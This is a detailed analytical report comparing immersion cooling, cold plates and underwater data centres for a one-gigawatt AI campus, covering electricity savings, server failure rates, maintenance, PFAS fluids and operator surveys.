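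The study covers general-purpose processors, and the team was still working on a version for AI chips when it published. An AI campus with cold plates already has most of the savings the study found for liquid cooling. Microsoft doesn't sell immersion tanks, so it has little reason to exaggerate their benefits. At the time, it was installing cold plates and not using immersion, partly because the fluids for two-phase tanks face regulatory scrutiny.

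### How the baseline produces the claim

A large percentage saving from immersion cooling can represent a small amount of electricity. *Sustainable Edge Computing* (2023) reports that two-phase tanks cut cooling consumption by up to 95% and reach a PUE of 1.02–1.03, compared with an industry average of 1.55. The two claims agree, since going from 1.55 to 1.03 removes 95% of the overhead. But the same paper puts the average for hyperscale operators at 1.1, and from there the same tank would remove only 70% of a much smaller overhead.

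The table shows what a PUE of 1.03 would save against different baselines. The last column applies each change to the 6.2 TWh of computing in the one-gigawatt example, at 8.34 cents per kWh.

| Baseline | PUE | Cut in overhead | Cut in total electricity | Saving a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inefficient air-cooled hall | 2.0 | 97% | 49% | $502 million |
| Industry average in *Sustainable Edge Computing* | 1.55 | 95% | 34% | $269 million |
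| One-gigawatt example | 1.14 | 79% | 10% | $57 million |
| Hyperscale average in *Sustainable Edge Computing* | 1.1 | 70% | 6% | $36 million |
| Cold plates without chillers (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.07 | 57% | 4% | $21 million |

Haghshenas and colleagues state that immersion halves energy use, but they likewise assume a PUE of 2 for ordinary air cooling. They calculate that immersion would allow 9.8% more computing per unit of electricity than Google's air-cooled data centres, for which they use a PUE of 1.12. Suppliers' figures also need scrutiny. The PUE of 1.02 often given for the BitFury group's 40 MW installation, with 160 two-phase tanks, comes from a brochure by 3M, which sold fluid for such tanks.

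Cold plates show similarly large percentage savings against a poor baseline. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) simulates a mid-sized data centre in Tampa, Florida, where warm-water cold plates cut total energy use by 37.9% compared with air cooling and eliminated on-site water use. The PUE fell from 1.43 to 1.25, which explains a cut of only 13%. For the total to fall by 37.9%, the electricity counted as computing must also have fallen by 29%, far more than most estimates of what server fans use. The modellers checked their software against another model, but such a large fall would need confirmation at a real site.

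### What the saving is worth at one gigawatt

Cutting the PUE of the one-gigawatt example from 1.14 to 1.03 would save 0.68 TWh a year, worth $57 million, or 0.7% of the yearly cost of $8.5 billion. If the company would otherwise have used cold plates at a PUE of 1.07, the saving falls to 0.25 TWh, worth $21 million, or 0.2% of the yearly cost.

Even these sums are generous, because a PUE of 1.03 leaves only 0.03 kWh per kWh of computing for pumps, dry coolers, lighting and all electrical losses. Backup power systems that are 95% efficient would alone lose more than that. Many published values for immersion cover only a tank and its cooling equipment, so comparing them with a whole site's PUE attributes savings to the tank that only better electrical equipment could provide. The 1.07 for cold plates includes some electrical losses, though Zhang and colleagues assumed very small ones.

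Cold plates may also come close to the immersion tank's best results. Researchers at WCEC, a cooling research centre at the University of California, Davis, modelled a design with cold plates and a dry cooler. In the model, cooling used 2.1% as much power as computing on a 40 °C day. If the design works as modelled, using an immersion tank instead would save almost no additional power.

The saving would be worth more to a company that can't get a larger grid connection. Lowering a constant PUE from 1.07 to 1.03 would let the same connection supply 39 MW more computing. At a margin of 20% over full cost, the extra computing would earn about $66 million a year, three times the electricity saving. But the tank would have to save as much power on the hottest afternoon as it does on average, and in a very hot place its dry cooler might then also need a chiller or a water spray.

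### Server fans

PUE usually counts the fans inside servers as part of computing, so it misses any power saved on them. In *Cooling Matters*, Latif, Shafique and colleagues (2026) compared two servers with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs each, one cooled by air and the other by cold plates on its GPUs and processors. While fine-tuning five language models, the air-cooled server drew an average of 6.3 kW and the liquid-cooled one 5.2 kW, nearly a fifth less. The GPUs accounted for only 0.16 kW of the gap. Most of the rest was probably fans, since the air-cooled server had eight and the other four, although the servers also had different processors.

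That leaves about 1 kW, or 16% of the air-cooled server's power, as an upper estimate of what the fans that liquid cooling made unnecessary had used. Haghshenas and colleagues cite a lower estimate, that removing server fans saves 5–10% of IT electricity. In an air-cooled version of the one-gigawatt example, saving 5–10% would be worth $26–52 million a year, and saving 16% would be worth $83 million. When liquid cooling replaces air cooling, removing the fans can therefore save as much as the whole improvement in PUE.

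Compared with cold plates, immersion can save only the power used by the remaining fans. *Assessment of Cooling Strategies for High Compute Density Data Centers* (Narayanan, 2026) compared the power, including that of fans and pumps, that each system uses indoors to move heat from the chips to the facility water. All the systems received facility water at 30 °C. The last column again applies the results to the one-gigawatt example.

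| Cooling inside the building | Power used, as a share of computing | Computing per square metre of floor | Electricity cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 2.00% | 5.4 kW | $10 million |
| Cold plates on main chips, air for the rest | 0.65% | 18.9 kW | $3.4 million |
| Cold plates on all components | 0.14% | 82.7 kW | $0.7 million |
| Single-phase immersion | 1.08% | 16.3 kW | $5.6 million |

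Immersion used more electricity indoors than either version of cold plates, because pumping oil through the tank takes more power than pumping water through narrow plates. The immersion result is less reliable than the others, because Narayanan relied on figures from manufacturers and earlier research rather than modelling immersion.

The model probably also understates fan power. It puts fans at 2% with air cooling, including the room's air handlers, while the H100 measurements suggest up to 16% for server fans alone. If the model understates the fans that remain with cold plates by the same factor of eight, their share would be about 5%, worth $27 million a year. An immersion tank could save most of that on today's partly air-cooled racks. But the potential saving is shrinking because Nvidia's Vera Rubin is fully liquid-cooled (Sahota, 2026, *What Happened to Immersion Cooling?*).

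### Tanks, fluid and buildings

Immersion could still pay for itself if it made data centres cheaper to build. Haghshenas and colleagues cite a study by Schneider Electric, which sells data-centre equipment. At 10 kW per rack, the study puts capital costs at $7.02 per watt for air cooling and $6.98 for immersion. (Haghshenas and colleagues later describe this 4-cent gap as about 4%, but it is 0.6% of the price.) At 40 kW per rack, immersion costs $6.02 per watt, which is $1 less than air cooling at 10 kW. That saves $1 billion per gigawatt, or $130 million a year at Epoch's factor for buildings.

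The larger saving comes from fitting more computing into each rack, which cold plates also do. NVL72 racks already draw about 120 kW with cold plates. In Narayanan's comparison, a hall with cold plates on every component holds five times as much computing per square metre as one with single-phase tanks. A tank lies flat and uses little of the room's height. The Navy's tank reached only 22% of the density of the rack it replaced. Narayanan puts full immersion and full cold-plate cooling in the same cost bracket.

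The fluid can add a large cost. Haghshenas and colleagues report that Coles and Herrlin priced theirs at $75 a litre. A gigawatt of computing needs 4,000 tanks at 250 kW per tank, the density 3M gives for BitFury. If each tank has the volume of a standard rack, about 1,800 litres, and fluid fills half of it, the first filling costs about $270 million, or $35 million a year. That is more than the $21 million saved on electricity compared with cold plates, and it excludes the tanks and the replacement of any fluid that escapes. At 100 kW per tank, the fluid would cost about $90 million a year. Mineral oil for single-phase tanks should cost much less, so the cost of fluid is mainly a problem for two-phase cooling.

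Coles and Herrlin calculated that a two-phase tank would take 33 years to pay for itself, even assuming a cheaper enclosure and less fluid. That is much longer than the servers in the one-gigawatt example last, which is about five and a half years.

### The effect on computing output

In the one-gigawatt example, servers and networking cost $6.2 billion a year, so a 1% change in the work they do is worth about $62 million, more than the electricity saving from reducing the PUE to 1.03. Microsoft hoped its immersion tank would let servers run above their rated power during busy hours, such as when many people join video meetings after lunch.

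Latif and colleagues' measurements of H100 servers suggest that keeping chips cooler does little to speed up ordinary AI work. In a stress test, each GPU in the server with cold plates performed 17% more calculations per second than its air-cooled counterpart, but the average gain was only 0.3% when the servers trained or fine-tuned eight actual models. Immersion would add to these gains only if it cooled the chips better than cold plates do.

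Single-phase tanks seem to cool the hottest chips less well. Sahota cites a finding by the university's researchers that current single-phase methods cannot remove enough heat from the hottest components. In Narayanan's comparison, the GPUs in the tank had to run at 1,100 watts, while the liquid-cooled servers used GPUs rated at 1,400. This 21% cut in power would reduce computing output by a smaller percentage, because chips become more efficient when they run slower. But even a 5% loss of output would be worth about $310 million a year, 15 times the value of the electricity that the tank would save compared with cold plates. Two-phase tanks can handle more powerful chips, but operators have little experience with them.

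## Underwater data centres: results of the sea trials

An underwater data centre keeps its servers dry in a sealed vessel cooled by the surrounding sea, unlike an immersion tank, which puts the servers themselves in liquid. Microsoft's trial vessel had very few server failures in two years, and a Chinese company now runs two commercial sites. But underwater data centres' efficiency figures are no better than those of good sites on land, and their servers are very hard to repair or replace.

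### How the vessels work

The servers sit in racks inside a steel vessel built to withstand water pressure. A cable on the seabed supplies electricity and carries data. Scientific American's *China Is Putting Data Centers in the Ocean to Keep Them Cool* describes a design in which pumps push seawater through radiators at the backs of the racks. The radiators absorb the servers' heat, and the warmed water flows back to the sea. Such a site consumes no fresh water, and it needs no chiller if the sea is cool enough.

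Microsoft filled its vessel with dry nitrogen at normal atmospheric pressure, because nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen. No technician could enter, so servers that failed stayed off. Microsoft's *Project Natick* describes a plan to leave each vessel alone for up to five years, then raise it, fill it with new computers and sink it again. The vessels were meant to last at least 20 years.

### Project Natick

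Microsoft's first vessel held a single rack. It spent 105 days in about 30 feet (9 metres) of water off California in 2015, without leaks or hardware failures, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Undersea Data Center*. Microsoft reports a PUE of 1.07 for this phase, the same value Zhang and colleagues simulate for cold plates on land with the chillers off.

The second vessel, Northern Isles, was 12.2 metres long and held 864 ordinary servers in 12 racks. Microsoft lowered it 117 feet (36 metres) to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands in June 2018 and raised it on 9 July 2020. It drew 240 kW, about as much as two of Nvidia's NVL72 racks.

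Microsoft announced that the servers at sea had failed at one eighth the rate of those on land. DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports that six of 855 servers (0.7%) failed at sea in just over 25 months, compared with eight of 135 (5.9%) in an ordinary data centre. Microsoft gives a slightly higher total of 864 servers at sea.

The ratio of one eighth is only a rough estimate because so few servers failed. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate at sea runs from one twenty-fourth to one third of the rate on land, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the calculation assumes that servers fail independently, although all 855 shared one vessel. A second vessel with a leak or a bad batch of parts could have given a very different result.

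Microsoft's team thought the main causes were the nitrogen and the absence of people bumping into components. DCD adds the steady temperature outside the vessel. The trial changed all of these at once, so it can't show how much each one mattered. Microsoft hoped to use the findings on land. If the nitrogen and the absence of people explain most of the effect, a sealed hall on land could have the same benefit.

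The result is also hard to apply to AI. Each Northern Isles rack averaged 20 kW, a sixth of the power of an NVL72 rack, and the servers drew less than 300 watts each. Microsoft did not test whether densely packed, liquid-cooled GPUs would survive as well.

### Why Microsoft stopped

In 2024, four years after raising its last vessel, Microsoft confirmed that the project had ended. Noelle Walsh, who runs its cloud operations, told DCD, "I'm not building subsea data centers anywhere in the world." She said the trial had worked and that the company would apply the lessons elsewhere. She did not explain the decision beyond saying that Microsoft's research had become "very focused". In a separate statement, Microsoft said it would keep using Natick as a research platform, for example to work on liquid immersion.

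Walsh did not say that the vessels cost too much. In 2020 Ben Cutler, who led the project, had said that Natick's failure rate was "considerably better" than the rate at which, according to his economic model, a vessel would match a data centre on land. He gave no figures from the model. Microsoft's decision not to build more vessels is some evidence against the economic case, because a company that believed it had a much cheaper way to build data centres would probably have kept using it.

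### Hainan and Shanghai

Both Chinese sites are projects of HiCloud, also called Hailanyun, a subsidiary of the marine technology company Beijing Highlander. HiCloud lowered a pilot into the sea off the island province of Hainan in December 2022. *Data hubs advance digital economy* (Wang and Chen, 2025) reports that the company finished the first phase of a commercial site there in November 2023 and opened an AI computing centre in February 2025. The module it added that month is 18 metres long and holds more than 400 servers, according to Tropical Hainan's *The Future of Data is Underwater*. HiCloud plans 100 modules in three phases. ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* describes 100 units as already submerged, but that number is probably the planned total.

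*Beneath the waves* (w.media, 2025) reports a statement by HiCloud's general manager, Su Yang, that the Hainan data centre had "zero server failure" and needed no on-site maintenance. That would be a better record than Natick's, but the claim comes from the builder and includes neither the number of servers nor a comparison group.

The Shanghai site is about 10 kilometres offshore, near a wind farm. Caixin Global's *Beneath the Sea, China Tests the Future of AI Power* (2026) dates its commercial launch to February 2026. The power equipment is on a platform above the water, where crews can reach it, and the servers are in a 1,950-tonne cabin below. Data Center Frontier's *Innovations in Offshore Data Centers* lists China Telecom and LinkWise among the reported users or participants.

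The part of the site in operation has a capacity of 2.3 MW, according to Zhang's *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai* (2026) and the Chinese news site Huanqiu. Huanqiu counts 192 racks of about 12 kW each, which gives the same total. The 24 MW given in many reports is the planned capacity of both phases. In August 2026, the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai accelerates development of green power direct connection* (2026) described the site as in operation. Caixin Global had reported in June that work on the second phase would begin later in the year.

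The whole project should cost 1.6 billion yuan, or about $223 million. HiCloud had raised just over 100 million yuan from investors by 2025, so the second phase depends heavily on other sources of money.

### What the electricity claims assume

The claimed savings for Shanghai all come from the companies involved. HiCloud says its figure of at least 30% comes from an assessment made with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. The table shows the PUE of the land site in each comparison, calculated by dividing the Shanghai site's claimed PUE of 1.15 by the share of electricity that remains after the claimed saving.

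| Claim for Shanghai | Reported by | Implied PUE on land |
|---|---|---|
| 22.8% less electricity | China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026) | 1.49 |
| At least 30% less electricity | Scientific American | 1.64 or more |
| 61 million kWh saved a year | ESG News' *China’s $226 Million Undersea Data Center Cuts Land And Water Use* | 1.48 |

The last row holds only if the site draws 24 MW every hour of the year. The part now running could save only about 6 million kWh.

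A PUE of about 1.5 is realistic for many older data centres. Huanqiu gives 1.4 to 1.6 as the usual range on land. But the one-gigawatt example already has a PUE of 1.14, and moving it to a site with a PUE of 1.15 would add about $5 million a year to its electricity bill. Even Natick's 1.07 would save only $36 million a year, or 0.4% of the yearly cost.

At 0.75 yuan per kWh, the price Caixin Global reports, 61 million kWh is worth 46 million yuan ($6.4 million) a year. Using Epoch's factor for buildings, this would justify spending up to $49 million (22% of the project's price) more than a comparable site on land would cost. It would not justify any extra spending compared with an efficient site on land.

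Cheaper power could matter more than cooling. HiCloud buys the site's electricity through the state grid at more than double the cost of buying directly from the wind farm, according to Caixin Global, although China Daily reports that the supply bypasses the grid. Halving the price for a 24 MW site would save about 79 million yuan a year. Shanghai also plans to connect other industrial users directly to wind and solar farms, so this advantage doesn't require putting servers in the sea.

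### What a vessel saves and what it costs

Underwater cooling does save fresh water, but that water is cheap. Chen Xiyi, the project's leader, told Huanqiu that conventional cooling for 2.3 MW would need 40,000 tonnes of water a year. This is about 2 litres per kWh, a plausible intake for a cooling tower. At the average US commercial price, the water would cost $59,000 a year. Dry coolers on land would save the same amount.

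China Daily reports a cut in land use of more than 90%. This could be valuable near a crowded port, though land is usually a small part of a data centre's cost. The table uses an assumed land share of 5% of the $12 billion cost of buildings, land and utility works in the one-gigawatt example.

| Effect of moving the one-gigawatt example into the sea | Change in yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Electricity, if PUE falls from 1.14 to 1.07 | –$36 million |
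| Water and sewage, at 1 litre per kWh | up to –$20 million |
| 90% less land, at a 9% cost of capital | about –$50 million |
| Unrepaired servers, at Natick's failure rate at sea | +$52 million |
| Unrepaired servers, at the land group's failure rate | about +$430 million |

The last two rows are alternatives. Both assume that servers fail at a steady rate over five years and stay off until the vessel is raised. At Natick's failure rate of 0.33% a year, an average of 0.8% of the servers would be out of use, which would cost more than the electricity saved. At the land group's rate of 2.8% a year, the average would be about 7%, which would cost several times all the savings combined. A sealed vessel therefore needs Natick's low failure rate just to come close to paying for itself, and nobody has shown that AI servers would achieve it.

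In the favourable case, about $54 million a year is left, enough to cover roughly $0.4 billion of additional construction cost for pressure vessels, sea cables and ships, or 3.5% on top of the $12 billion. The vessel would also reduce the cost of repair staff, but in the example, staff, maintenance, taxes and water together cost only about $0.1 billion a year.

The vessels themselves may be affordable, since the Shanghai budget comes to $9.3 million per MW, less than the $12 million per MW in Epoch's model. The comparison is loose, because construction costs less in China, HiCloud has built only a tenth of the capacity, and it is unclear from the reports whether the budget includes servers.

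### Why AI chips are a poor fit

Failures under water cost more when the hardware is expensive. Suppose a vessel the size of the Shanghai cabin held 2.3 MW of NVL72 racks, or 19 racks. At the prices in the one-gigawatt example, its servers would cost about $14 million a year, so one dead rack would waste roughly $750,000 a year. Raising the vessel to fix it would idle the other 18 racks, which would cost about $500,000 over two weeks. Even before paying for a barge and crew, raising the vessel for a single rack would be worthwhile only if the planned retrieval were more than about eight months away.

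Raising a vessel also depends on the weather. Sinking and retrieving Northern Isles each took a full day and required unusually calm seas. A gigawatt of computing would take about 4,200 vessels of that size. On a five-year cycle, crews would have to raise more than two vessels a day and sink as many. With 2.3 MW modules, the total falls to 435 vessels and 87 retrievals a year, which is more manageable but still a large marine operation.

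The planned five-year cycle is close to how long data-centre companies expect to keep their servers, so the main difficulty is upgrading before it ends. If chips that did twice as much work per watt appeared in the third year, a company on land with a fixed power supply could install them and double its output. A company with a sealed vessel would have to wait two more years or pay for an early retrieval. Data Center Frontier also objects that sealing servers away clashes with the fast replacement of AI chips. Hardware that could run undisturbed for ten years has little extra value if, as w.media reports, most of it is out of date in three to five.

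Sealed vessels make more sense for cheaper servers that do steady work for years, especially near coastal cities with little land. Microsoft also considered small military and remote sites. It said a vessel could be operating within 90 days of leaving the factory, and that speed might justify a higher price where building on land would take much longer.

### Heat released into the sea

The main environmental objection is that the vessels warm the water around them. Warmer water holds less oxygen, and according to a 2022 paper cited by Scientific American, submerged data centres could harm marine life during a marine heatwave, when the sea is already unusually hot.

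Measurements so far show little warming. The Christian Science Monitor's *Underwater tech* reports that after the first Natick trial, Microsoft's researchers found none beyond a few inches from the vessel. The researchers later wrote that water just metres downstream would be "a few thousandths of a degree warmer at most". This is physically reasonable, because warming a cubic metre of seawater by 1 °C takes about 4.1 MJ, so a current of 0.6 metres per second flowing past the side of Northern Isles would warm by about 0.003 °C. Tidal currents at the site reach 4 metres per second.

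HiCloud answers critics by citing a 2020 test in the Pearl River in southern China, in which one of its pods warmed the surrounding water by less than 1 °C. Fast Company Middle East reports that the company gives the same limit for Hainan. Both figures come from HiCloud, and they mean little without the distance from the pods at which it measured.

Small pods are also a poor guide to large sites. To keep the water's average temperature rise to 1 °C, the 2.3 MW now running off Shanghai needs a flow of about 0.6 cubic metres of seawater a second, and the planned 24 MW would need about 6. A gigawatt of computing with a PUE of 1.15 would need about 280. A strong current could supply that, but a sheltered bay might not, and modules placed close together would warm one another's water. Experts interviewed for Eco-Business' *Concerns raised as data centres go underwater in China* want more information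 on the environmental effects before the technology expands. To get a permit, any company planning hundreds of megawatts would probably need a model of the local currents and independent temperature measurements in summer.

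## Maintenance: service experience and operator surveys

AI servers break down far more often than the ordinary servers that Microsoft sank off Orkney, so easy access for repairs matters more. Technicians can open an immersion tank, unlike a sealed vessel on the seabed, but repairing a server in a tank takes more steps than repairing one in a rack. In the one-gigawatt example, immersion saves at most $57 million of electricity a year compared with ordinary cooling (0.7% of the yearly cost) and $21 million compared with cold plates (0.2%). A small amount of extra downtime could cancel either saving.

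### How often AI servers fail

IBM found that 2–5% of the hardware in its AI clusters failed each month and that many of the failures required vendor repair, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from such faults. If the percentage refers to servers, that is 24 to 60 failures a year per 100 servers, compared with about three per 100 in Microsoft's comparison group on land.

The one-gigawatt example holds about 576,000 GPUs (8,000 racks of 72). At eight GPUs per server, that would be 72,000 servers, which would have 48 to 120 failures a day at IBM's rates.

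Training records give a second estimate. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of a cluster with 504 GPUs, cites an estimate that a cluster with 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes. At the same rate per GPU, the campus would have about 280 failures a day.

Many of these failures don't need a technician. *Leto* (2026) distinguishes failures that let training resume on the same hardware from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs by restarting on the same machines, while in a study of 256 GPUs the share was 73%. At those rates, 75 to 215 failures a day at the campus would need more than a restart, though some would need only a remote reset. Both estimates suggest that technicians would make roughly 100 repairs a day.

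*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) provides the newest detailed record, a breakdown of the interruptions to a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. The percentages imply about 680 interruptions, 78% of them from hardware. GPU memory caused 155, and faulty GPU computing circuits caused 50. Only one came from a sensor or the thermal interface, the material that carries heat from the chip to its cooler. The job still spent 95–97% of its time on useful training.

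An older record, from 2024, covers Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days to silent data corruption, in which a chip returns wrong results without reporting an error. The newer job had 37 interruptions in a category that also includes other numerical errors.

Newer chips are not necessarily more reliable. *Leto* cites a finding that Nvidia's H100 had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100, possibly because it has more memory. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 0.057% of the network links between Alibaba's servers and switches failed each month. At that rate, with one link per GPU, the campus would have about 11 link failures a day.

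### Replacing a part

Whatever the cooling method, software first moves the work off the faulty server and shuts it down. In an air-cooled rack, a technician then unplugs the cables, slides the server out on rails, lifts the lid, swaps the part and returns the server to the rack for testing. The technician can usually replace some parts, such as power supplies, without opening the lid.

A server with cold plates also has coolant hoses to disconnect, usually with self-sealing couplings. If the faulty part is a GPU, the technician has to remove its cold plate, clean off the old thermal paste, apply new paste and refit the plate. The technician must then check the loop for leaks and trapped air before restarting the server.

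To service an immersed server, a technician opens the tank, disconnects the cables, lifts the server out vertically with a hoist and lets the fluid drain back. The repair can start only once the server is on a bench or tray that catches the remaining drips, and often only after cleaning. Read and Schulz (2023), who work for Equinix, a company that rents out data-centre space, write in *Exploring Liquid Cooling for Next-Gen Business Applications* that the process can be "challenging and messy". They advise that immersion may not suit customers who often move or change servers. They give no repair times, and suppliers rarely publish any.

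Two-phase tanks are harder to service. *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*, an Uptime Institute report (Davis and Bizo, 2023), says that opening the tank to reach one server also opens the coolant loop, so all the other servers in the tank have to slow down or even shut down. Vapour can also escape, and ICT Today (2025) recommends air monitoring to detect leaks.

One design avoids some of these problems by sealing each server in its own case with a small pool of fluid. The case fits an ordinary rack and is easier to remove without dripping. But the small pool heats up faster than a tank if the cooling fails.

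The fluid can also damage equipment. It may dissolve chemicals out of plastics or carry dirt from one server to the rest, and Davis and Bizo warn that an incompatible fluid can cause abnormally high failure rates. Read and Schulz advise checking plastics, tapes and the optical parts of network connections before immersing a server. Fluid in the gap of an optical connector can distort the light signal.

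Fluid can creep out of an immersion tank along the inside of a cable. The tank maker Submer (2026) prevents this with a panel that joins special cables in the fluid to standard ones in a dry zone. Submer advertises 99.999% availability, or about five minutes of downtime a year, but only for a twin tank with separate backup power equipment and under specific operating conditions.

Immersion tanks are heavy, and each takes up about three cabinet spaces. The fluid in a 900-litre tank, if fluorinated, weighs roughly 1.6 kilograms per litre, or 1.4 tonnes in total, not counting the steel and servers. A new building can have a floor strong enough for this weight, but an older one with raised floors may not have one.

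Warranties are another risk, since some don't cover immersed servers. A company would need its suppliers' agreement before immersing $26 billion of servers and networking equipment.

### How much extra downtime cancels the saving

The one-gigawatt example costs about $970,000 for each hour of the year. If idle servers cost as much as working ones, 59 extra hours of downtime a year would cancel immersion's saving over ordinary cooling, and 21 hours would cancel its saving over cold plates.

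These are averages across all servers, so the limit for a single repair depends on how many servers it stops. The table assumes IBM's failure rates, 4,000 tanks with 18 servers each, and training jobs that use 32,000 GPUs.

| What stops during the repair | Extra time per repair that cancels the saving over cold plates | Extra time per repair that cancels the saving over ordinary cooling |
|---|---|---|
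| The faulty server | 36–89 hours | 98–244 hours |
| A whole two-phase tank | 2–5 hours | 5–14 hours |
| A whole training job | 0.5–1.3 minutes | 1.5–3.7 minutes |

If only the faulty server stops, draining and cleaning would have to add a day and a half to every repair to cancel the saving over cold plates, and they might take a few hours. If a two-phase tank has to shut down whenever someone opens it, a much shorter delay would cancel the saving. Waiting to open the tank until several servers have failed doesn't help much, because each faulty server would then be idle for longer.

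The limits for a whole training job are so short because large jobs keep all their servers synchronised. One failed component can halt the job and leave the other chips idle (*MCCL*, 2026). Companies therefore keep spare servers ready. Software replaces the faulty server with a spare and restarts the job from its last saved state, without waiting for the repair.

With spare servers, a slow repair costs the campus the use of one server rather than a stopped job. If each repair took a day longer, the campus would need 0.07–0.16% more servers, which would cost $4–10 million a year. If opening a two-phase tank stopped everything inside it, the spares would have to be in other tanks.

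A site that answers users' requests can send them to other servers, so it loses little from downtime if it has unused capacity. The lost hours cost more at busy times or when every chip is in use.

### A cost model with downtime penalties

Honadel's (2025) University of Maryland thesis, *Quantifying the Cost of Data Center Cooling Approaches Including Service-Level Agreements*, simulates cooling equipment failures. Most cost models of cooling ignore failures or treat maintenance as a fixed percentage. In Honadel's model, each chiller, pump and other component has a random time to failure and a random repair time. When a component without a working backup fails, the data centre stops, and its owner may owe customers a penalty.

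Honadel applied the model to a laboratory data centre at Georgia Tech with 40 servers in ten racks, and calculated how long an investment in cooling would take to pay for itself under different contracts:

| Penalty in the contract | Time to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 years |
| $5,000 per minute of total downtime beyond 8 minutes a month | 0.684 years |
| $5,000 per minute of any single outage beyond 8 minutes | 0.633 years |
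| $100,000 per interruption after the first each month | Never |

The last result needs caution because some of the differences in the table may be due to chance. Both systems in this comparison were equally reliable, so their penalties should be the same on average and cancel out. Honadel makes this point about a related test, in which raising the penalty left the average break-even time almost unchanged.

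The thesis is more useful for showing why the type of penalty matters. Ten one-minute outages can cost far more than one ten-minute outage if each forces a long calculation to restart. The same is true of AI training.

In another case, Honadel added a second chiller so that the site could keep running if the first failed. The second chiller paid for itself in 0.963 years. Liquid cooling with cold plates broke even against air cooling in 0.233 years. The thesis doesn't model immersion, and penalties of $5,000 a minute are very high for a laboratory with 40 servers, so the exact times are of little use for estimating payback at a large AI campus.

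### The fluid in two-phase tanks

The fluids commonly used in two-phase tanks are PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances), chemicals that hardly break down in the environment. Some harm human health. 3M, which supplied the fluid for the Navy and Microsoft trials, announced in December 2022 that it would stop making all PFAS by the end of 2025.

A company with a two-phase tank needs fluid for many years, to replace what escapes and to fill new tanks. Switching to another supplier's product means testing the new fluid with every material in the servers.

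Replacements for the PFAS fluids used in two-phase tanks have been slow to arrive. In 2023, Lucas Beran of the market research firm Dell'Oro expected safer fluids to be ready only in 2026 or 2027, according to Fierce Network's *Immersion cooling tech is hot. What are hyperscalers waiting for?* There is still little public evidence of large-scale use of a PFAS-free fluid in these tanks.

Replacing lost fluid is also expensive. In the one-gigawatt example, the first filling costs $270 million. Losing 8% of it each year would cost about $21 million annually, as much as immersion saves in electricity compared with cold plates. At IBM's failure rates, an 8% annual loss equals 6 to 16 litres each time a technician opens a tank to repair a server.

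Single-phase immersion tanks can use oils without PFAS, but they have more trouble cooling the hottest chips. The supply problem therefore affects two-phase immersion, the kind that would suit AI best.

### The case for immersion

Supporters say most service problems come from unfamiliarity. Maikel Bouricius of Asperitas, which makes single-phase tanks, told Fierce Network, "With the right tooling and operation procedures, it doesn't have to be messy". Asperitas supplies a tool cart and a server lift. Bouricius acknowledged that "nobody in data center space is trained for these kinds of environments".

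The break-even figures partly support this view. If a trained technician with a good hoist needs an extra hour or two, and only one server stops, the delay costs very little. But training takes time, and staff are already scarce. In the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), more than half of the operators had difficulty finding qualified people for open jobs.

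Supporters also expect immersed servers to fail less often. The servers have no fans to wear out or cause vibration, their temperature is steadier, and the fluid keeps out dust, humidity and corrosive gases. Davis and Bizo accept the reasoning but call the benefit "largely unproven".

Even a small improvement in reliability could be worth more than the electricity saving. If the whole campus lost 3–5% of its output, as the job on 32,000 GPUs did, the loss would be $255–425 million a year, valued at cost. If hardware failures accounted for 78% of that loss, reducing them by a tenth would save about $20–33 million a year. This is an upper estimate, because failures caused only some of the lost time.

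But a tenth more failures would cost just as much, and the electronics in the Navy's tank failed often. It is also unclear how many AI failures better cooling would prevent. Many of the interruptions in the newer training record came from faults in the chips and their memory, which removing fans may do little to prevent.

### What operators use

The Uptime Institute's latest cooling survey with openly published results ran from April to June 2025. *DLC adoption remains slow and steady* (2025) reports the answers of 512 respondents, who were asked to select every type of cooling their organisation used. The most common was air cooling from units around the edge of the room, used by 75%, while 22% used direct liquid cooling, which covers both cold plates and immersion.

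The samples are much smaller when only users of liquid cooling are counted. *Operators warming up to dielectric cold plates* (Davis, 2025) reports that 60% of 65 companies with liquid cooling had water cold plates. In an earlier survey by the Uptime Institute (2024), the share was 64% among 94 users, and no other type of liquid cooling had more than 30%.

451 Research, part of S&P Global, surveyed a panel of 985 IT decision-makers in November and December 2025 and got very different results (Liu, 2026, *Data center infrastructure is rapidly evolving to meet AI workload demands*). Respondents who managed AI work could again choose several answers.

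| Cooling used for AI work | Share in the 451 Research survey |
|---|---|
| Two-phase immersion | 49% |
| Air | 44% |
| Two-phase cold plates | 42% |
| Single-phase cold plates | 36% |
| Single-phase immersion | 33% |

Two-phase immersion is unlikely to be the most common way to cool AI servers, because its main fluid supplier has left the business and the leading AI racks use cold plates. IT managers may not know how a data centre cools their servers, especially if they rent space in it. Some may have counted a small trial or misunderstood the term. The report also gives the same three percentages for when respondents expect two power technologies to become widely available, which suggests a copying error or careless answers.

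Uptime's figures are more plausible, but they don't measure how much AI computing each system cools. A company with one test tank counts as much as one with thousands of racks. Nearly half of the liquid-cooling users in the 2024 survey used it in less than 10% of their racks. Cloud and hosting providers made up only 3% of respondents in 2025, although they own many of the largest AI sites.

Most of the data centres in these surveys also have little need for liquid cooling. Donnellan and colleagues found that 76% had no racks of 30 kW or more, which is a quarter of what an NVL72 rack draws. Liquid cooling is far more common among AI servers, where the technology publication DIGITIMES expected its share to pass 50% in 2026.

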